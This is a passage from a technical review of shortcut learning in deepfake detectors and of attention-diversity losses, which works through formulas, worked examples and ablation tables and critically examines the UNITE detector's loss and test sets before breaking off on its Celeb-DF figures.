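Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. A shape-to-texture ratio doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue, because 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label for the original conflict images, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's 21%, so most answers matched neither. People also often disagreed about which textures they were seeing. Kim and colleagues built clearer images from 20 classes, on which convolutional networks recognised 46% of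 the shapes and 63% of the textures.

Classifiers still rely mostly on texture in conflict tests, as standard image encoders did in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026). Both kinds of test show that older convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale structure. Whether that structure counts as texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined.

### Why forgery detectors attend to the face

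In action recognition, the person is the intended evidence and the scene is the shortcut. In forgery detection, the intended evidence is wherever the forger made a change, and in the standard datasets that is the face. Uddin, Tasnim and Oh (2026), in *Face2Parts*, list the contents of several of them:

| Dataset | People | Real clips | Fake clips | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 977 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Swapped or re-animated faces |
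| Celeb-DF, version 2 | 59 | 590 | 5,639 | Swapped faces |
| DFD | 28 | 363 | 3,068 | Undisclosed, probably swapped faces |
| WLDR (world leaders) | 6 | 595 | 87 | Swapped faces |
| Presidential Deepfake Dataset | 2 | 16 | 16 | Altered lip movements |

A face swap changes the face and leaves the background as it was, as *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-aware AutoEncoder* points out. Write x for a frame of the real clip, e for the new face and m for a mask that is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. The fake frame is then

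x′ = m·e + (1 − m)·x

Outside the face, x′ and x are identical. A rule that uses only those pixels must give both frames the same answer, so it gets one wrong. On a balanced set of such pairs, its accuracy is exactly 50%, however large the network or long the training. Training can reduce the loss below that of guessing only by using pixels inside the mask.

The background in this training data contains no signal, unlike the weaker cue in the previous section's two-cue example, so training does not teach the network what an edited background looks like. Focusing on the face solves the training task correctly and becomes a shortcut only when the edits are elsewhere. Such data would be expected to produce the face-centred heatmaps seen in UNITE without its extra loss term.

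Real datasets do not fit the formula exactly, because processing a clip can leave traces over the whole frame, and compression in particular can become a cue. But the formula still explains why adding more face swaps alone would not teach a detector about backgrounds, since the new pairs would still differ only at the face.

Many detectors crop the frame to the face before the network receives it. Uddin and colleagues attribute much of the poor transfer between kinds of forgery to this reliance on the face region alone. These detectors cannot detect edits outside the crop, because the network never receives that part of the frame. No loss term can correct this, since an attention-diversity loss on a cropped face can only spread attention among the eyes, mouth, skin and whatever margin the crop includes.

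### Cues inside the face

A detector that attends to the face may still use only a small part of it. In *Locate and Verify*, Shuai, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argue that existing detectors depend on a few dominant regions, such as the mouth, the eyes or the edge where the new face meets the old skin, and neglect others that also contain traces of forgery.

Uddin and colleagues compared CLIP features from face crops and lip crops. Lips alone gave better results than the whole face on the FaceSwap and NeuralTextures parts of FaceForensics++ and on the Presidential Deepfake Dataset. The Presidential Deepfake result is unsurprising because the forger altered the lips. But FaceSwap replaces more of the face, so the location of the edit can't fully explain the results. If the encoder resizes every crop to the same input size, the mouth covers far more pixels in a lip crop than in a face crop,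 which may also help.

They then combined features from the full frame, the face, both eyes, the nose and the lips. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real example, where 50% is chance. With one version of CLIP and single frames, the combination raised the AUC from 85.25% to 92.27% on NeuralTextures and from 83.16% to 90.85% on the presidential clips, though the presidential test set had only 12 clips. On another dataset, DFDC, the combination did slightly worse than the face alone, 98.41% against 99.39%. These results show that face crops leave useful evidence unused on some forgeries, but not which of the added inputs supplied it or whether closer views of the same pixels would have been enough.

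Classifiers can also use a person's identity as a cue. Dong and colleagues argued in 2023 that detectors trained only to separate real from fake also learn the identities of the people they see, and that this makes them perform worse on new data. They called the effect implicit identity leakage. It is plausible because swapped faces in the datasets tend to mix features of two people, so they may not match anyone in the real clips. A network could therefore learn to label unfamiliar faces as fake instead of detecting traces of editing. This rule would work on new clips of the same people but fail on people who weren't in the training data.

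Datasets that show only a few people make this harder to rule out. In Uddin and colleagues' tests on WLDR, all three versions of CLIP reached an AUC of 100% from a face crop alone. WLDR has 682 clips of six world leaders, so the training and test clips probably show the same people. The models could have reached that score by detecting forgery, by recognising the politicians, or by doing both.

Identity is also a difficult case for attention-diversity losses. The eyes, nose, mouth and jaw all help identify a person, so a detector could spread its attention evenly across the face and still base its decision on who the person is.

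### Detectors that rely on untouched regions

Some detectors appear to have the opposite fault of relying on regions that the forgery left untouched. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-aware AutoEncoder* set out to correct this fault, and its evidence for it comes from heatmaps. The existing methods it describes reach 99% accuracy on held-out data but fall to around 50%, the level of guessing, on forgeries made by other techniques.

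Shuai and colleagues found something similar in Xception, a convolutional network common in forgery detection, after training it on NeuralTextures. The highlighted areas were diffuse and included untouched skin and regions outside the face. When the network classified a fake correctly, the highlights tended to fall on the manipulated region.

The argument from paired frames doesn't rule this out, because it assumes one fake for each real clip. Suppose a studio backdrop appears in one real clip and ten fakes, and a garden in one real clip and one fake. A detector that uses only the background can then put the probability of "fake" at 10/11 for the studio and 1/2 for the garden. Celeb-DF has almost ten fakes for each real clip, so its fakes could easily be spread unevenly over backgrounds. Shuai and colleagues say that detectors overfit to the background, which recurs often in training data.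 A detector could also memorise individual backgrounds, though this would help only on test clips that reuse them.

The evidence for the fault is indirect, since a diffuse heatmap may only mean that the heatmap method is imprecise. Correct answers that coincide with highlights on the forged area are suggestive, but a forgery that is easy to detect could produce both. A stronger test would keep the forged face, replace the background with one from an unrelated clip, and measure how much the "fake" score changes.

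If both faults are real, they need different corrections. A detector that ignores everything outside the face needs to attend to more of the frame. Spreading attention could make a detector that memorises backdrops worse, because correcting that fault means attending to less of the frame.

### Do pretrained encoders already favour faces?

Many detectors start from an image encoder that another team trained on general photographs, so the preference for faces might already exist before any training on forgery data. The studies above offer only indirect evidence on this.

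Uddin and colleagues' results show that CLIP's features retain enough detail to separate real from forged faces when the face fills the input, but not how much weight CLIP gives to a face that occupies a twentieth of a frame. Zhou and colleagues found that both CLIP and SigLIP2 named the scene's action far more often than the person's, which is evidence against a general preference for people. But a face may reveal little about whether someone is skating or cutting a pineapple, so an encoder could represent faces in great detail and still name the scene's action.

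To test whether a detector inherits part of its preference for faces from its encoder, an experimenter could use the encoder before any training on forgeries. They would blank out either the face or an equally large and detailed patch elsewhere in each frame, and compare how much the encoder's output changes. A larger change for faces would mean that the detector inherits part of its preference. Without such a result, the structure of the datasets is the better-supported explanation, because it would lead a detector to rely on the face even if the encoder treated every region alike.

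## How does a loss push a model to attend to several regions?

The extra term in an attention-diversity loss may measure how much the attention maps overlap, how far apart they are as probability distributions, or how much the features they collect differ. The choice affects what the model learns because some of these losses are lowest when the maps cover very little of the image.

### Overlap between heads

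Researchers first used one such penalty in text classification and later adapted it for speech and video. In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) built a network that turns each word of a text into a vector and then takes 30 weighted averages of these vectors, each with its own attention weights. The classification loss did not require the 30 sets of weights to differ, and heat maps showed that many of them concentrated on the same words.

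Put the weights in a matrix A, with one row per head and one column per word, or per region if the input is an image. The penalty is

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The entry of AAᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of the weights of heads i and j, so the penalty splits into two sums:

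P = Σ_i (a_i·a_i − 1)² + Σ_{i≠j} (a_i·a_j)²

The sum over pairs penalises overlap, and is zero when no region gets weight from more than one head. The sum over single heads penalises breadth. Each head's weights add up to 1, so a_i·a_i equals 1 if all the weight is on one region and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n regions. Lin and colleagues wanted to penalise breadth because they intended each head to pick out a single aspect of the text.

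The derivative of P with respect to a_ik, the weight of head i on region k, shows how the two sums act during training:

4(a_i·a_i − 1)a_ik + 4 Σ_{j≠i} (a_i·a_j)a_jk

The first part is zero or negative, so gradient descent raises the weight, most strongly where head i already places the most weight. The second part lowers the weight wherever other heads place theirs. Since the softmax keeps each head's total weight at 1, the penalty pushes the heads toward sharp peaks in different places.

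Lin and colleagues had also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Maximising it made training unstable. They suspect this was because it drove many weights towards zero. The divergence contains logarithms of the weights, which fall without limit as the weights approach zero.

With the overlap penalty, accuracy in predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews rose from 61.74% to 64.21%, and accuracy in predicting Twitter users' age groups rose from 79.27% to 80.45%. The penalty made little difference on a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the Yelp reviews, the 30 heads without the penalty did no better than a similar network with no attention (61.99%). The test sets held only 2,000 reviews and 4,000 tweets, so chance may explain part of the gains.

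### Two heads and four regions

Suppose a video frame has four regions, a face, a torso, a wall and a window, and a model has two heads. Both heads put 0.7 of their weight on the face and 0.1 on each of the other regions. A head's dot product with itself is then 0.7² + 3(0.1²) = 0.52. The heads are identical, so their dot product with each other is also 0.52:

P = 2(0.52 − 1)² + 2(0.52)² = 0.46 + 0.54 = 1.00

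If the second head's peak moves to the torso, the dot product between the heads falls to 0.16, and P falls to 0.46 + 0.05 = 0.51. Now suppose instead that both heads spread their weight evenly, with 0.25 on each region. Every dot product is 0.25:

P = 2(0.25 − 1)² + 2(0.25)² = 1.125 + 0.125 = 1.25

This is worse than when both heads concentrated on the face, although each head now covers the whole frame. The penalty reaches zero when each head puts all its weight on a different region, such as one on the face and the other on the torso. The wall and the window then get no attention. UNITE uses a different loss, but if its 12 heads reached zero on this penalty, they would attend to 12 of the 729 tokens in a frame, less than 2%.

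Making heads differ and making attention broad are therefore separate aims. A penalty can make heads differ while making attention less broad, and two heads can both have broad attention and be identical.

In *Speaker diarisation using 2D self-attentive combination of embeddings*, Sun, Zhang and Woodland (2019) met this problem in meeting recordings, where the task is to work out who spoke when. They point out that the penalty reaches its minimum only when each head concentrates on a different single input, so they replace the identity matrix with a diagonal matrix whose entries λ_i set a target for each a_i·a_i. A target of 1 favours a single peak, and 1/n favours an even spread. In the four-region frame, a target of 0.5 for both heads would make the penalty zero only if each head split its weight equally between two regions and the heads shared no region.

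Sun and colleagues gave three of their five heads the original target and let the other two have smoother attention. On meetings with speakers who were not in the training data, the share of speech assigned to the wrong speaker fell from 20.55% to 15.97% for one network, but only from 14.95% to 14.75% for another.

### Distances between attention distributions

Weights that add up to 1 form a probability distribution over regions, so a distance between distributions can also measure how different two maps are. Li, Bak and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Regularized Spatiotemporal Attention for Video-based Person Re-identification*, used the Hellinger distance for this purpose. Their task is to match video clips of the same pedestrian from different cameras. Other people or objects often hide part of the body, so they wanted several attention maps that would each find a different body part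 or belonging. The network divides each frame into a grid of 8 by 4 cells. For maps i and j with weights s_ik and s_jk on cell k, the squared Hellinger distance is

H² = 1 − Σ_k √(s_ik s_jk)

It is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no cell in common. The penalty has the same form as P, but with a matrix R that holds the square roots of the weights:

Q = ‖RRᵀ − I‖² = Σ_{i≠j} (1 − H²_ij)²

The square roots remove the pressure towards single cells. Each diagonal entry of RRᵀ is a sum of √s·√s, which is the sum of a map's weights and always equals 1. A map can therefore cover a person's whole upper body without raising Q, as long as the other maps put no weight there. But spreading weight more widely doesn't in itself lower Q. Two heads that each spread their weight evenly over all cells are identical, so they get the maximum of 2.00, the same as two heads with a shared peak on the face.

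Q also gives small shared weights more importance than P does. In the four-region frame, moving the second peak to the torso cuts the pair term of P by about 90%, but cuts Q only from 2.00 to 1.06, because both heads still have some weight everywhere and the square roots enlarge the small values. Training with Q therefore still pushes the heads strongly to reduce overlap after their peaks have separated.

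Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on three data sets. The figures below give the percentage of searches in which the best match was the right person.

| Penalty | PRID2011 | iLIDS-VID | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| P (overlap) | 86.5 | 64.5 | 74.0 |
| Q (Hellinger) | 86.7 | 68.6 | 77.0 |

The overlap penalty improved accuracy on one data set and slightly reduced it on the other two, while the Hellinger penalty improved it on all three. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger regions that Q permits.

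More maps were not always better. In a version that also weighted the frames over time, two maps did worse than one on all three data sets. Six maps did better than one, by 2.2 points on PRID2011, 5.0 on iLIDS-VID and 1.1 on MARS, and eight did slightly worse than six. The network was tested on people it had not seen in training, but they came from the same data sets, so these results are only weak evidence of how it would handle other changes in conditions.

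### Entropy and breadth

To make attention broader, a loss has to reward breadth directly. One measure of breadth is the entropy of the weights, −Σ_k a_k log a_k. It is 0 when one region has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, when the weight is even. Zhang, Shui and colleagues (2024), in *AEM*, add its negative to the classification loss:

L = L_CE + λ Σ_k a_k log a_k

The network classifies microscope slides, which can measure 100,000 pixels on a side. It cuts each slide into patches and takes an attention-weighted average of their features. Without the extra loss term, the attention tended to concentrate on a few patches. With one of the image encoders tested, the term raised the AUC from 94.5% to 96.7% on one data set, from 85.3% to 88.3% on another and from 83.1% to 87.4% on a third.

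A very large λ makes the weights even, so the attention module just takes a plain average. On the first data set, plain averaging reached an AUC of only 56.9%, close to chance, probably because a small tumour has little effect on the average of a whole slide. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose λ by its results on validation data.

The table compares the measures on the four-region frame. It gives entropy as a share of its maximum, both averaged over the two heads and calculated for the single map made by averaging their weights.

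| Arrangement of the two heads | P | Q | Average entropy of the heads | Entropy of the averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both peak on the face | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| One peaks on the face, one on the torso | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Both even | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One region each, no overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two regions each, no overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

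The average entropy of two attention heads stays the same when one head's peak moves to another region, such as the torso, so a loss that rewards average entropy doesn't affect whether the heads share a region. Average entropy is highest when both heads spread their attention evenly over the frame. The entropy of the heads' averaged map measures how much of the frame they cover together, and it is just as high when they split the frame between them as when each covers all of it evenly. The difference between the two entropies is zero for identical heads and grows as the heads diverge.

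*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) reports both entropies for a transformer trained without labels. The method picks a random box in each image and selects the heads with the most attention inside it. It then trains the network to produce, from those heads alone, the output that a second network gives for the cropped box. Another term in the loss does the same for the area outside the box. The loss doesn't compare heads directly. After this training, the average entropy of the heads was 0.749, compared with 0.884 under the standard method. The entropy of the averaged map was nearly the same, at 0.917 compared with 0.927. The heads' attention had become narrower and differed more from head to head, but together the heads covered no more of the image.

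The new attention maps outlined objects better, but a linear classifier on the network's features scored 81.8% on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for the standard method. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that attending to many places helps little on ImageNet because its photographs usually show one main object near the centre.

Some designs deliberately make heads both different and narrow. Wen, Shao and Lei (2026), in *CARE*, penalise the cosine similarity between heads, which is their dot product divided by the lengths of the two weight vectors. They add an entropy term with the opposite sign from that of Zhang and colleagues, because they want heads to single out small traits such as a bird's beak. On a data set of bird species, these two terms alone lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 73.4%. When the model also learned from the outputs of a second network, they raised it from 78.3% to 78.5%. (The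 Attention Diversification Loss for vision transformers also penalises similarity, but between the attention weights of different tokens.)

A possible reason for such drops in accuracy comes from *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026), which tested a cosine penalty on recordings of hand gestures. The penalty made the heads more different, but some heads became different by attending to uninformative noise. Any loss that only measures similarity allows this, since a head can lower the loss by moving to an unused region that contains no evidence, such as a blank wall in a face-swapped video.

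### Centres for the features of each map

A loss can also compare the features the heads produce instead of the regions they attend to. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) proposed penalties on the parameters that produce the attention weights, on the weights themselves, and on the resulting averaged features.

Hu, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *See Better Before Looking Closer*, used features to give each map a consistent role. Their network distinguishes similar categories, such as bird species or car models. It multiplies the image features by attention map k and pools the result into a vector f_k. The loss includes the term

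Σ_k ‖f_k − c_k‖²

where the centre c_k is a running average of the vectors that map k has produced so far. This pulls each map towards the same part in every image, so that one map might settle on heads and another on wings. But nothing in the term keeps the centres apart, and Hu and colleagues note that two maps might still settle on similar parts. They therefore also train on copies of the images in which they have erased the region under one randomly chosen map.

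Zhao and colleagues adapted this design to deepfake detection. Their network receives a cropped and aligned face of 380 by 380 pixels and computes several attention maps from a deep layer. It takes features from an early layer, where fine traces of editing are more likely to survive, and subtracts a locally averaged copy of them, which leaves mostly fine texture. It then uses each attention map to pool these texture features into a vector, and scales the vector to length 1 so that a faint map counts as much as a strong one.

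Their regional independence loss adds a push between the centres:

L_RIL = Σ_i Σ_j max(‖V_ij − c_j‖ − m_in, 0) + Σ_{k≠l} max(m_out − ‖c_k − c_l‖, 0)

V_ij is the feature vector that map j collects from image i, and c_j is the centre for map j. The first sum pulls each vector towards its centre by penalising any distance beyond the margin m_in. This margin is 0.05 for real faces and 0.1 for fakes, so a vector at a distance of 0.13 adds 0.08 to the sum if the face is real and 0.03 if it is fake. Zhao and colleagues set a larger margin for fakes because several forgery methods produced them, so their textures should vary more.

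The second sum pushes two centres apart until they are m_out = 0.2 from each other. This is a modest requirement if the centres also have length 1, since two unit vectors at that distance differ in direction by only about 11 degrees.

After each batch of B images, the centres move a small step towards the batch average:

new c_j = c_j − α(c_j − (1/B) Σ_i V_ij)

The step size α starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a tenth after every pass through the data. At 0.05, a centre needs about 14 batches to cover half the distance to a fixed average. Because the centres follow the features, training has to change the features that the maps collect in order to move the centres apart and lower the push term.

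The loss compares the feature vectors collected by the attention maps, not the maps' positions. Two identical maps collect identical vectors, so their centres coincide and the loss pushes them apart most strongly. But maps on the left and right eye might also collect similar vectors, and the loss would push their centres apart even though the maps don't overlap. The pull also depends on the label, with real faces held to tighter clusters than fakes. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come partly from better-organised features rather than more varied attention. UNITE's AD loss applies a similar pull and push to full video frames.

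### Collapse, landmarks and blurring

When Zhao and colleagues trained their network without this loss, only one map responded strongly, while the others were weak and captured nothing useful. Shrinking gradients would explain this, since the other maps receive only small updates once one map fits the training examples.

Collapse may depend on the rest of the network. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) trains small attention modules on top of a frozen image encoder and suggests that well-designed ones specialise in complementary regions. It also tests adding a penalty for similarity between their attention maps.

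The regional independence loss stopped the attention maps in Zhao and colleagues' network from overlapping. However, their pictures of the maps show that the separated regions still responded most strongly to the same salient features, the landmarks of the face, so the maps were still not capturing different information.

To correct this, they changed the training images. For each image I, they pick one attention map at random, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result A*. They then mix the image with a blurred copy:

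I′ = (1 − A*)·I + A*·I_blurred

The blurred copy replaces the original where the chosen map is strongest, and the image stays sharp where the map is zero. Blurring removes fine texture along with many traces of editing, so the network has to find evidence elsewhere to classify the altered image. With both the loss and the blurring, the maps responded to different parts of the face.

Zhao and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and measured accuracy on that data set and AUC on Celeb-DF. They compared the blurring with a harder version that erases the region. They also compared their loss with additive margin softmax, which also draws feature vectors towards a centre.

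| Added loss | Change to training images | FaceForensics++ accuracy (%) | Celeb-DF AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.74 | 64.86 |
| Additive margin softmax | None | 96.49 | 64.23 |
| Regional independence | None | 97.38 | 65.85 |
| Additive margin softmax | Erasing | 96.53 | 63.73 |
| Regional independence | Erasing | 97.24 | 64.40 |
| Additive margin softmax | Blurring | 96.78 | 66.42 |
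| Regional independence | Blurring | 97.60 | 67.44 |

The regional independence loss alone raised the AUC on Celeb-DF by about 1.0 point, and blurring added another 1.6. Additive margin softmax gave no gain on its own, which suggests that drawing features towards a centre is not enough. With blurring, it gained 2.2 points, so blurring helped on new data even without the push between centres. The table has no row for blurring without an added loss, so the effect of blurring alone is unknown. Erasing lowered the AUC with either loss, perhaps because it creates unnatural holes or removes too much of the face.

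A separate test varied the number of maps. The version with one map used neither the loss nor the blurring.

| Number of maps | Celeb-DF AUC (%) | FaceForensics++ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.30 | 97.26 |
| 2 | 65.74 | 97.51 |
| 3 | 66.86 | 97.35 |
| 4 | 67.44 | 97.60 |
| 5 | 66.82 | 97.39 |

On Celeb-DF, four maps beat one by only 0.14 points, while two, three and five maps did worse than one. Zhao and colleagues give one figure per setting, so a difference this small could easily be chance. Comparing the two tables also shows that, without the loss or the blurring, the network with several maps scored 64.86%, about 2.4 points below the network with one map. The loss and the blurring therefore mostly made up for the drop caused by the extra maps.

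The full system improved on EfficientNet-B4, the plain convolutional network it is built on, which had an AUC of 64.29% on Celeb-DF. But the one-map version achieved nearly all of that improvement, so most of it probably came from the texture features and the way the network pools them. Another detector, Two Branch, reached 73.41% on the same test. On heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos, Zhao and colleagues' system was 88.69% accurate, compared with 90.43% for F3-Net, a detector designed for such videos. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of fine texture under compression.

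Celeb-DF has different people and forgeries of different quality from the training data, but its fakes are still face swaps. These experiments therefore test only whether separating attention within a face helps a model detect new face swaps.

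## What did attention-diversity training achieve in detecting synthetic video?

Kundu and colleagues presented UNITE at the CVPR conference in June 2025 as a detector for videos in which the forgery may lie outside the face, or in which no face appears. In their tests, with the training data held fixed, the attention-diversity (AD) loss raised accuracy from 33% to 100% on clips edited with AVID, and from 61% to 87% on a large collection of real and AI-generated video. It is less clear that a wider spread of attention caused these gains, because the loss, as printed, doesn't require the heads to attend to different places, and a model can score higher on some of the test sets simply by answering "fake" more often.

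### From video frames to a label

UNITE samples every other frame of a video and groups them into segments of 64. It resizes each frame to 384 by 384 pixels and passes it to SigLIP-So400m, an image encoder with 400 million parameters, pretrained on three billion examples. Each token from the encoder has 1,152 numbers, called channels. The encoder's parameters stay frozen, so only the four transformer blocks that follow, with 12 attention heads each, and the final classifier learn from the deepfake data.

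Kundu and colleagues chose frozen features because detectors often fail when they move from one deepfake dataset to another, and an encoder trained so broadly should depend less on any one dataset. They tried two, four, six and eight blocks. Four worked best on unfamiliar data, and deeper versions overfitted. Accuracy also rose as the number of frames increased from 1 to 64. When a clip is too short to fill a segment, UNITE repeats the last frame until it has 64, which matters for some of the results below.

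The training data combine the real and face-manipulated clips from FaceForensics++ with footage from the game Grand Theft Auto V, all labelled fake. The game footage comes from SAIL-VOS-3D, a dataset that other researchers built for separating objects in video. Kundu and colleagues count only 161 game clips for training and 41 for testing. But a graphics engine rendered every pixel in these clips, so a model can no longer fit the training labels by checking faces for edits. The game clips also have no real counterparts, so a model can identify one as fake from any trait of the game's graphics.

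### The AD loss

The loss works on the output of the first transformer block. Let A_hjk be the output of head h at token j and channel k, and let ξ_fjk be the SigLIP feature of frame f at the same token and channel. UNITE multiplies the two and sums over all tokens and channels:

P_hf = Σ_j Σ_k A_hjk ξ_fjk

This gives one number for each head and frame, which can be called the head's score, so a segment has 12 × 64 scores. A matrix C of the same shape holds a centre for each head. All centres start at zero, and after each batch of B = 32 segments they move a small step towards the batch's average scores:

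new C = C − η(C − (1/B) Σ_b P_b), with η = 0.05

The loss is the sum of a pull and a push:

L_within = max(‖P − C‖ − δ_within, 0)

L_between = Σ_{k≠l} max(δ_between − ‖C_k − C_l‖, 0)

The pull term draws each segment's scores towards the centres. The push term penalises any two heads whose centres are less than δ_between = 0.5 apart.

UNITE's attention-diversity loss has almost the same form as the regional independence loss that Zhao and colleagues had used on cropped faces. The two losses share the update rule for the centres and its initial step of 0.05. Both groups built on a 2017 method called Deep Fisher Faces, and Kundu and colleagues do not cite the version by Zhao and colleagues. The important difference is in what the centres describe. Zhao and colleagues kept a vector for each attention map, with an entry for every channel of the features it collected. UNITE sums over the channels,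 which leaves only one number per frame for each head.

The printed formulas may not match the program that produced the results. For a model with two classes, Kundu and colleagues set δ_within to 0.01 for one class and −2 for the other. A distance is never negative, so a margin of −2 only adds a constant 2 to the loss and leaves the gradient the same as with a margin of zero. By the formula, margins of −0.1 and −2 should train the same model, yet Kundu and colleagues tested them as separate settings in the supplement's sensitivity test. They found the most consistent results when the two margins had opposite signs, and suggested that the loss benefits from initial centres that are far apart. But in the paper, all the centres start at zero. The paper also describes the centres as class averages, although the matrix C has a row for each head rather than each class.

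### Two heads on one face

As printed, the push doesn't measure where the heads attend. Suppose a face token has two channels, with values (1, 0.2), and two heads output zero everywhere except at that token, where one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Their scores are 1 and 0.2. Once the centres have settled on these values, they are 0.8 apart, which exceeds the margin of 0.5. The push is then zero, even though both heads attend only to the face.

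Using 64 frames makes this easier. If two heads differ by the same amount d in every frame, the distance between their centres is d√64 = 8d, so a difference of 0.0625 per frame is enough. Each real token has 1,152 channels, so heads can produce different scores from the same face in many ways.

The push can also penalise heads that attend to different regions. If one head attends to the face and the other to a window, and both score 0.5 in every frame, their centres coincide and the push applies its maximum penalty. A plain overlap penalty of the kind Lin and colleagues used would handle both cases correctly if it compared how much weight each head puts on each token.

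Pushing the heads' scores apart rules out exact copies, since two heads with identical outputs have identical scores. The easiest way for training to make scores differ may be to move some heads to other regions, which would spread attention as a side effect, but the formula doesn't determine whether this happens.

The pull has no term for location either. It makes each head's scores similar from one video to the next, and it draws real and fake videos towards the same centres. Kundu and colleagues also plotted the learned features in two dimensions and found real and fake clips more clearly separated with the AD loss than without it. But nothing in the AD loss's formulas separates the two classes. If the code follows the printed formulas, the clearer separation must come indirectly, through the AD loss's effect on what the model can learn from the cross-entropy loss.

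### How the push reaches the network

L_between contains only the centres, which are running averages rather than network parameters. Whether this loss can change the network depends on how the program handles updates to the centres.

If the program stores the centres and treats them as constants during each training step, the derivative of the push with respect to every network parameter is zero. The push then adds to the reported loss, but of the two terms only the pull affects training.

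The program could instead compute the new centres from the current batch and let the gradient flow through that computation. Each new centre is 0.95 times the old one plus 0.05 times the batch's average score, so raising the average score by 1 raises the centre by 0.05. The gradient that reaches the network is therefore a twentieth as strong as it would be if the loss compared the average scores directly. Zhao and colleagues write that they optimise the centres by calculating the gradient for the feature vectors in each batch, which suggests a method like this. Kundu and colleagues don't specify which method they use.

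### The ablations

An ablation adds or removes one component of a system at a time to measure its effect. The table below combines the stepwise ablation by Kundu and colleagues with their results for the AD loss without game footage and for an AD loss with fixed centres. All figures are accuracies in percent. Celeb-DF and UADFV contain face-manipulated video, and the GTA-V column is for held-out game clips. The DeMamba column is for the test set of real and generated clips that Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) assembled in *DeMamba*.

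| Training | FF++ | Celeb-DF | UADFV | AVID | GTA-V | DeMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged SigLIP features, no transformer | 81.35 | 69.11 | 66.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.24 |
| Transformer | 96.81 | 70.03 | 91.04 | 0.00 | 17.46 | 55.48 |
| Transformer, AD loss | 99.53 | 72.61 | 94.12 | 41.67 | 60.16 | 61.47 |
| Transformer, game footage | 98.69 | 69.43 | 94.03 | 33.33 | 100.00 | 60.98 |
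| Transformer, game footage, AD loss with fixed centres | 95.43 | 80.07 | not given | 54.17 | 100.00 | 57.83 |
| Transformer, game footage, AD loss | 99.96 | 95.11 | 97.01 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 87.12 |

Combining the AD loss with the game footage improved detection much more than using either alone. On Celeb-DF, the score rose 2.6 points with the loss alone, fell 0.6 with the footage alone, and rose 25.1 with both. On DeMamba, it rose about 6 points with either one and 31.6 with both. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the more diverse training data, which lets the model learn more discriminative attention features through the AD loss.

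This fits the earlier argument that a face-swapped training set contains no signal in the background. Attending to the wall behind a speaker helps little until some training videos have a forged wall. The gain on Celeb-DF is harder to explain this way, because its forgeries are in the face, where the model already concentrated its attention without the AD loss.

The version with fixed centres shows that part of the gain needs no separation between heads. If the centres start at zero and never move, every pair stays at distance zero, so the push is constant and the pull becomes a penalty on large scores. This penalty alone raised accuracy on Celeb-DF by 10.6 points, compared with 25.7 for the full loss, and raised the number of AVID clips labelled correctly from 8 to 13. On DeMamba it reduced accuracy by about 3 points, so the large gain there depends on moving centres. Kundu and colleagues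 conclude that updating the centres is crucial, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the push, because moving the centres also changes the pull. Removing L_between while still letting the centres move would isolate it.

The team also replaced SigLIP with DINOv2, another pretrained image encoder. With game footage and no AD loss, this version scored 85.40% on Celeb-DF, 33.33% on AVID and 52.46% on DeMamba. Adding the loss raised these scores to 95.11%, 100% and 83.39%. On the project page for *UNITE*, the team concludes that the gain comes from the AD loss and doesn't depend on the encoder. The DINOv2 results support this, especially on DeMamba, where the gain of 31 points is slightly larger than with SigLIP. On Celeb-DF, however, the encoder did matter, since switching to DINOv2 without the AD loss raised the score by 16 points. With the loss, both encoders scored exactly 95.11%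 on Celeb-DF, a coincidence with no explanation in the supplement.

### AVID: 24 clips and no real ones

The AVID test has 24 clips that Kundu and colleagues collected from the website that accompanies AVID. All appear to be fake, because accuracy equals recall, the share of fakes that the model flags, in every row for this test. A program that labels every clip fake would score 100% on a test with no real clips. The rise from 8 correct answers to 24 therefore shows that the model became more likely to label such clips fake, but not that it can tell them from real ones.

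The website for *AVID* (2023) shows each source video next to its edited version, so the unedited sources could have served as a control. Running UNITE on them would show how many it classifies as real.

The clips also may not test the background as directly as their label suggests. The main results on the AVID website are eight clips with an extended frame, eight with a replaced object and eight with a new texture. That makes 24, so these are probably the test clips. Some clips in the last two groups edit the main subject, such as a car that becomes a Porsche and a woman whose coat becomes red leather. Kundu and colleagues add that the clips contain no human faces and that most show no people. A model that relies on edited faces would fail on these clips, as the model without the AD loss did, but the clips can't test whether the AD loss draws attention away from a visible face. A better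 test would put a real, talking person in front of a forged background.

### Celeb-DF: figures that do not fit together

Kundu and colleagues report that the full model has 95.11% accuracy on Celeb-DF but 68.75% recall, so it misses almost a third of the fakes. It could be 95% accurate only if fakes were rare in the test, but in Celeb-DF they outnumber real clips by almost ten to one.

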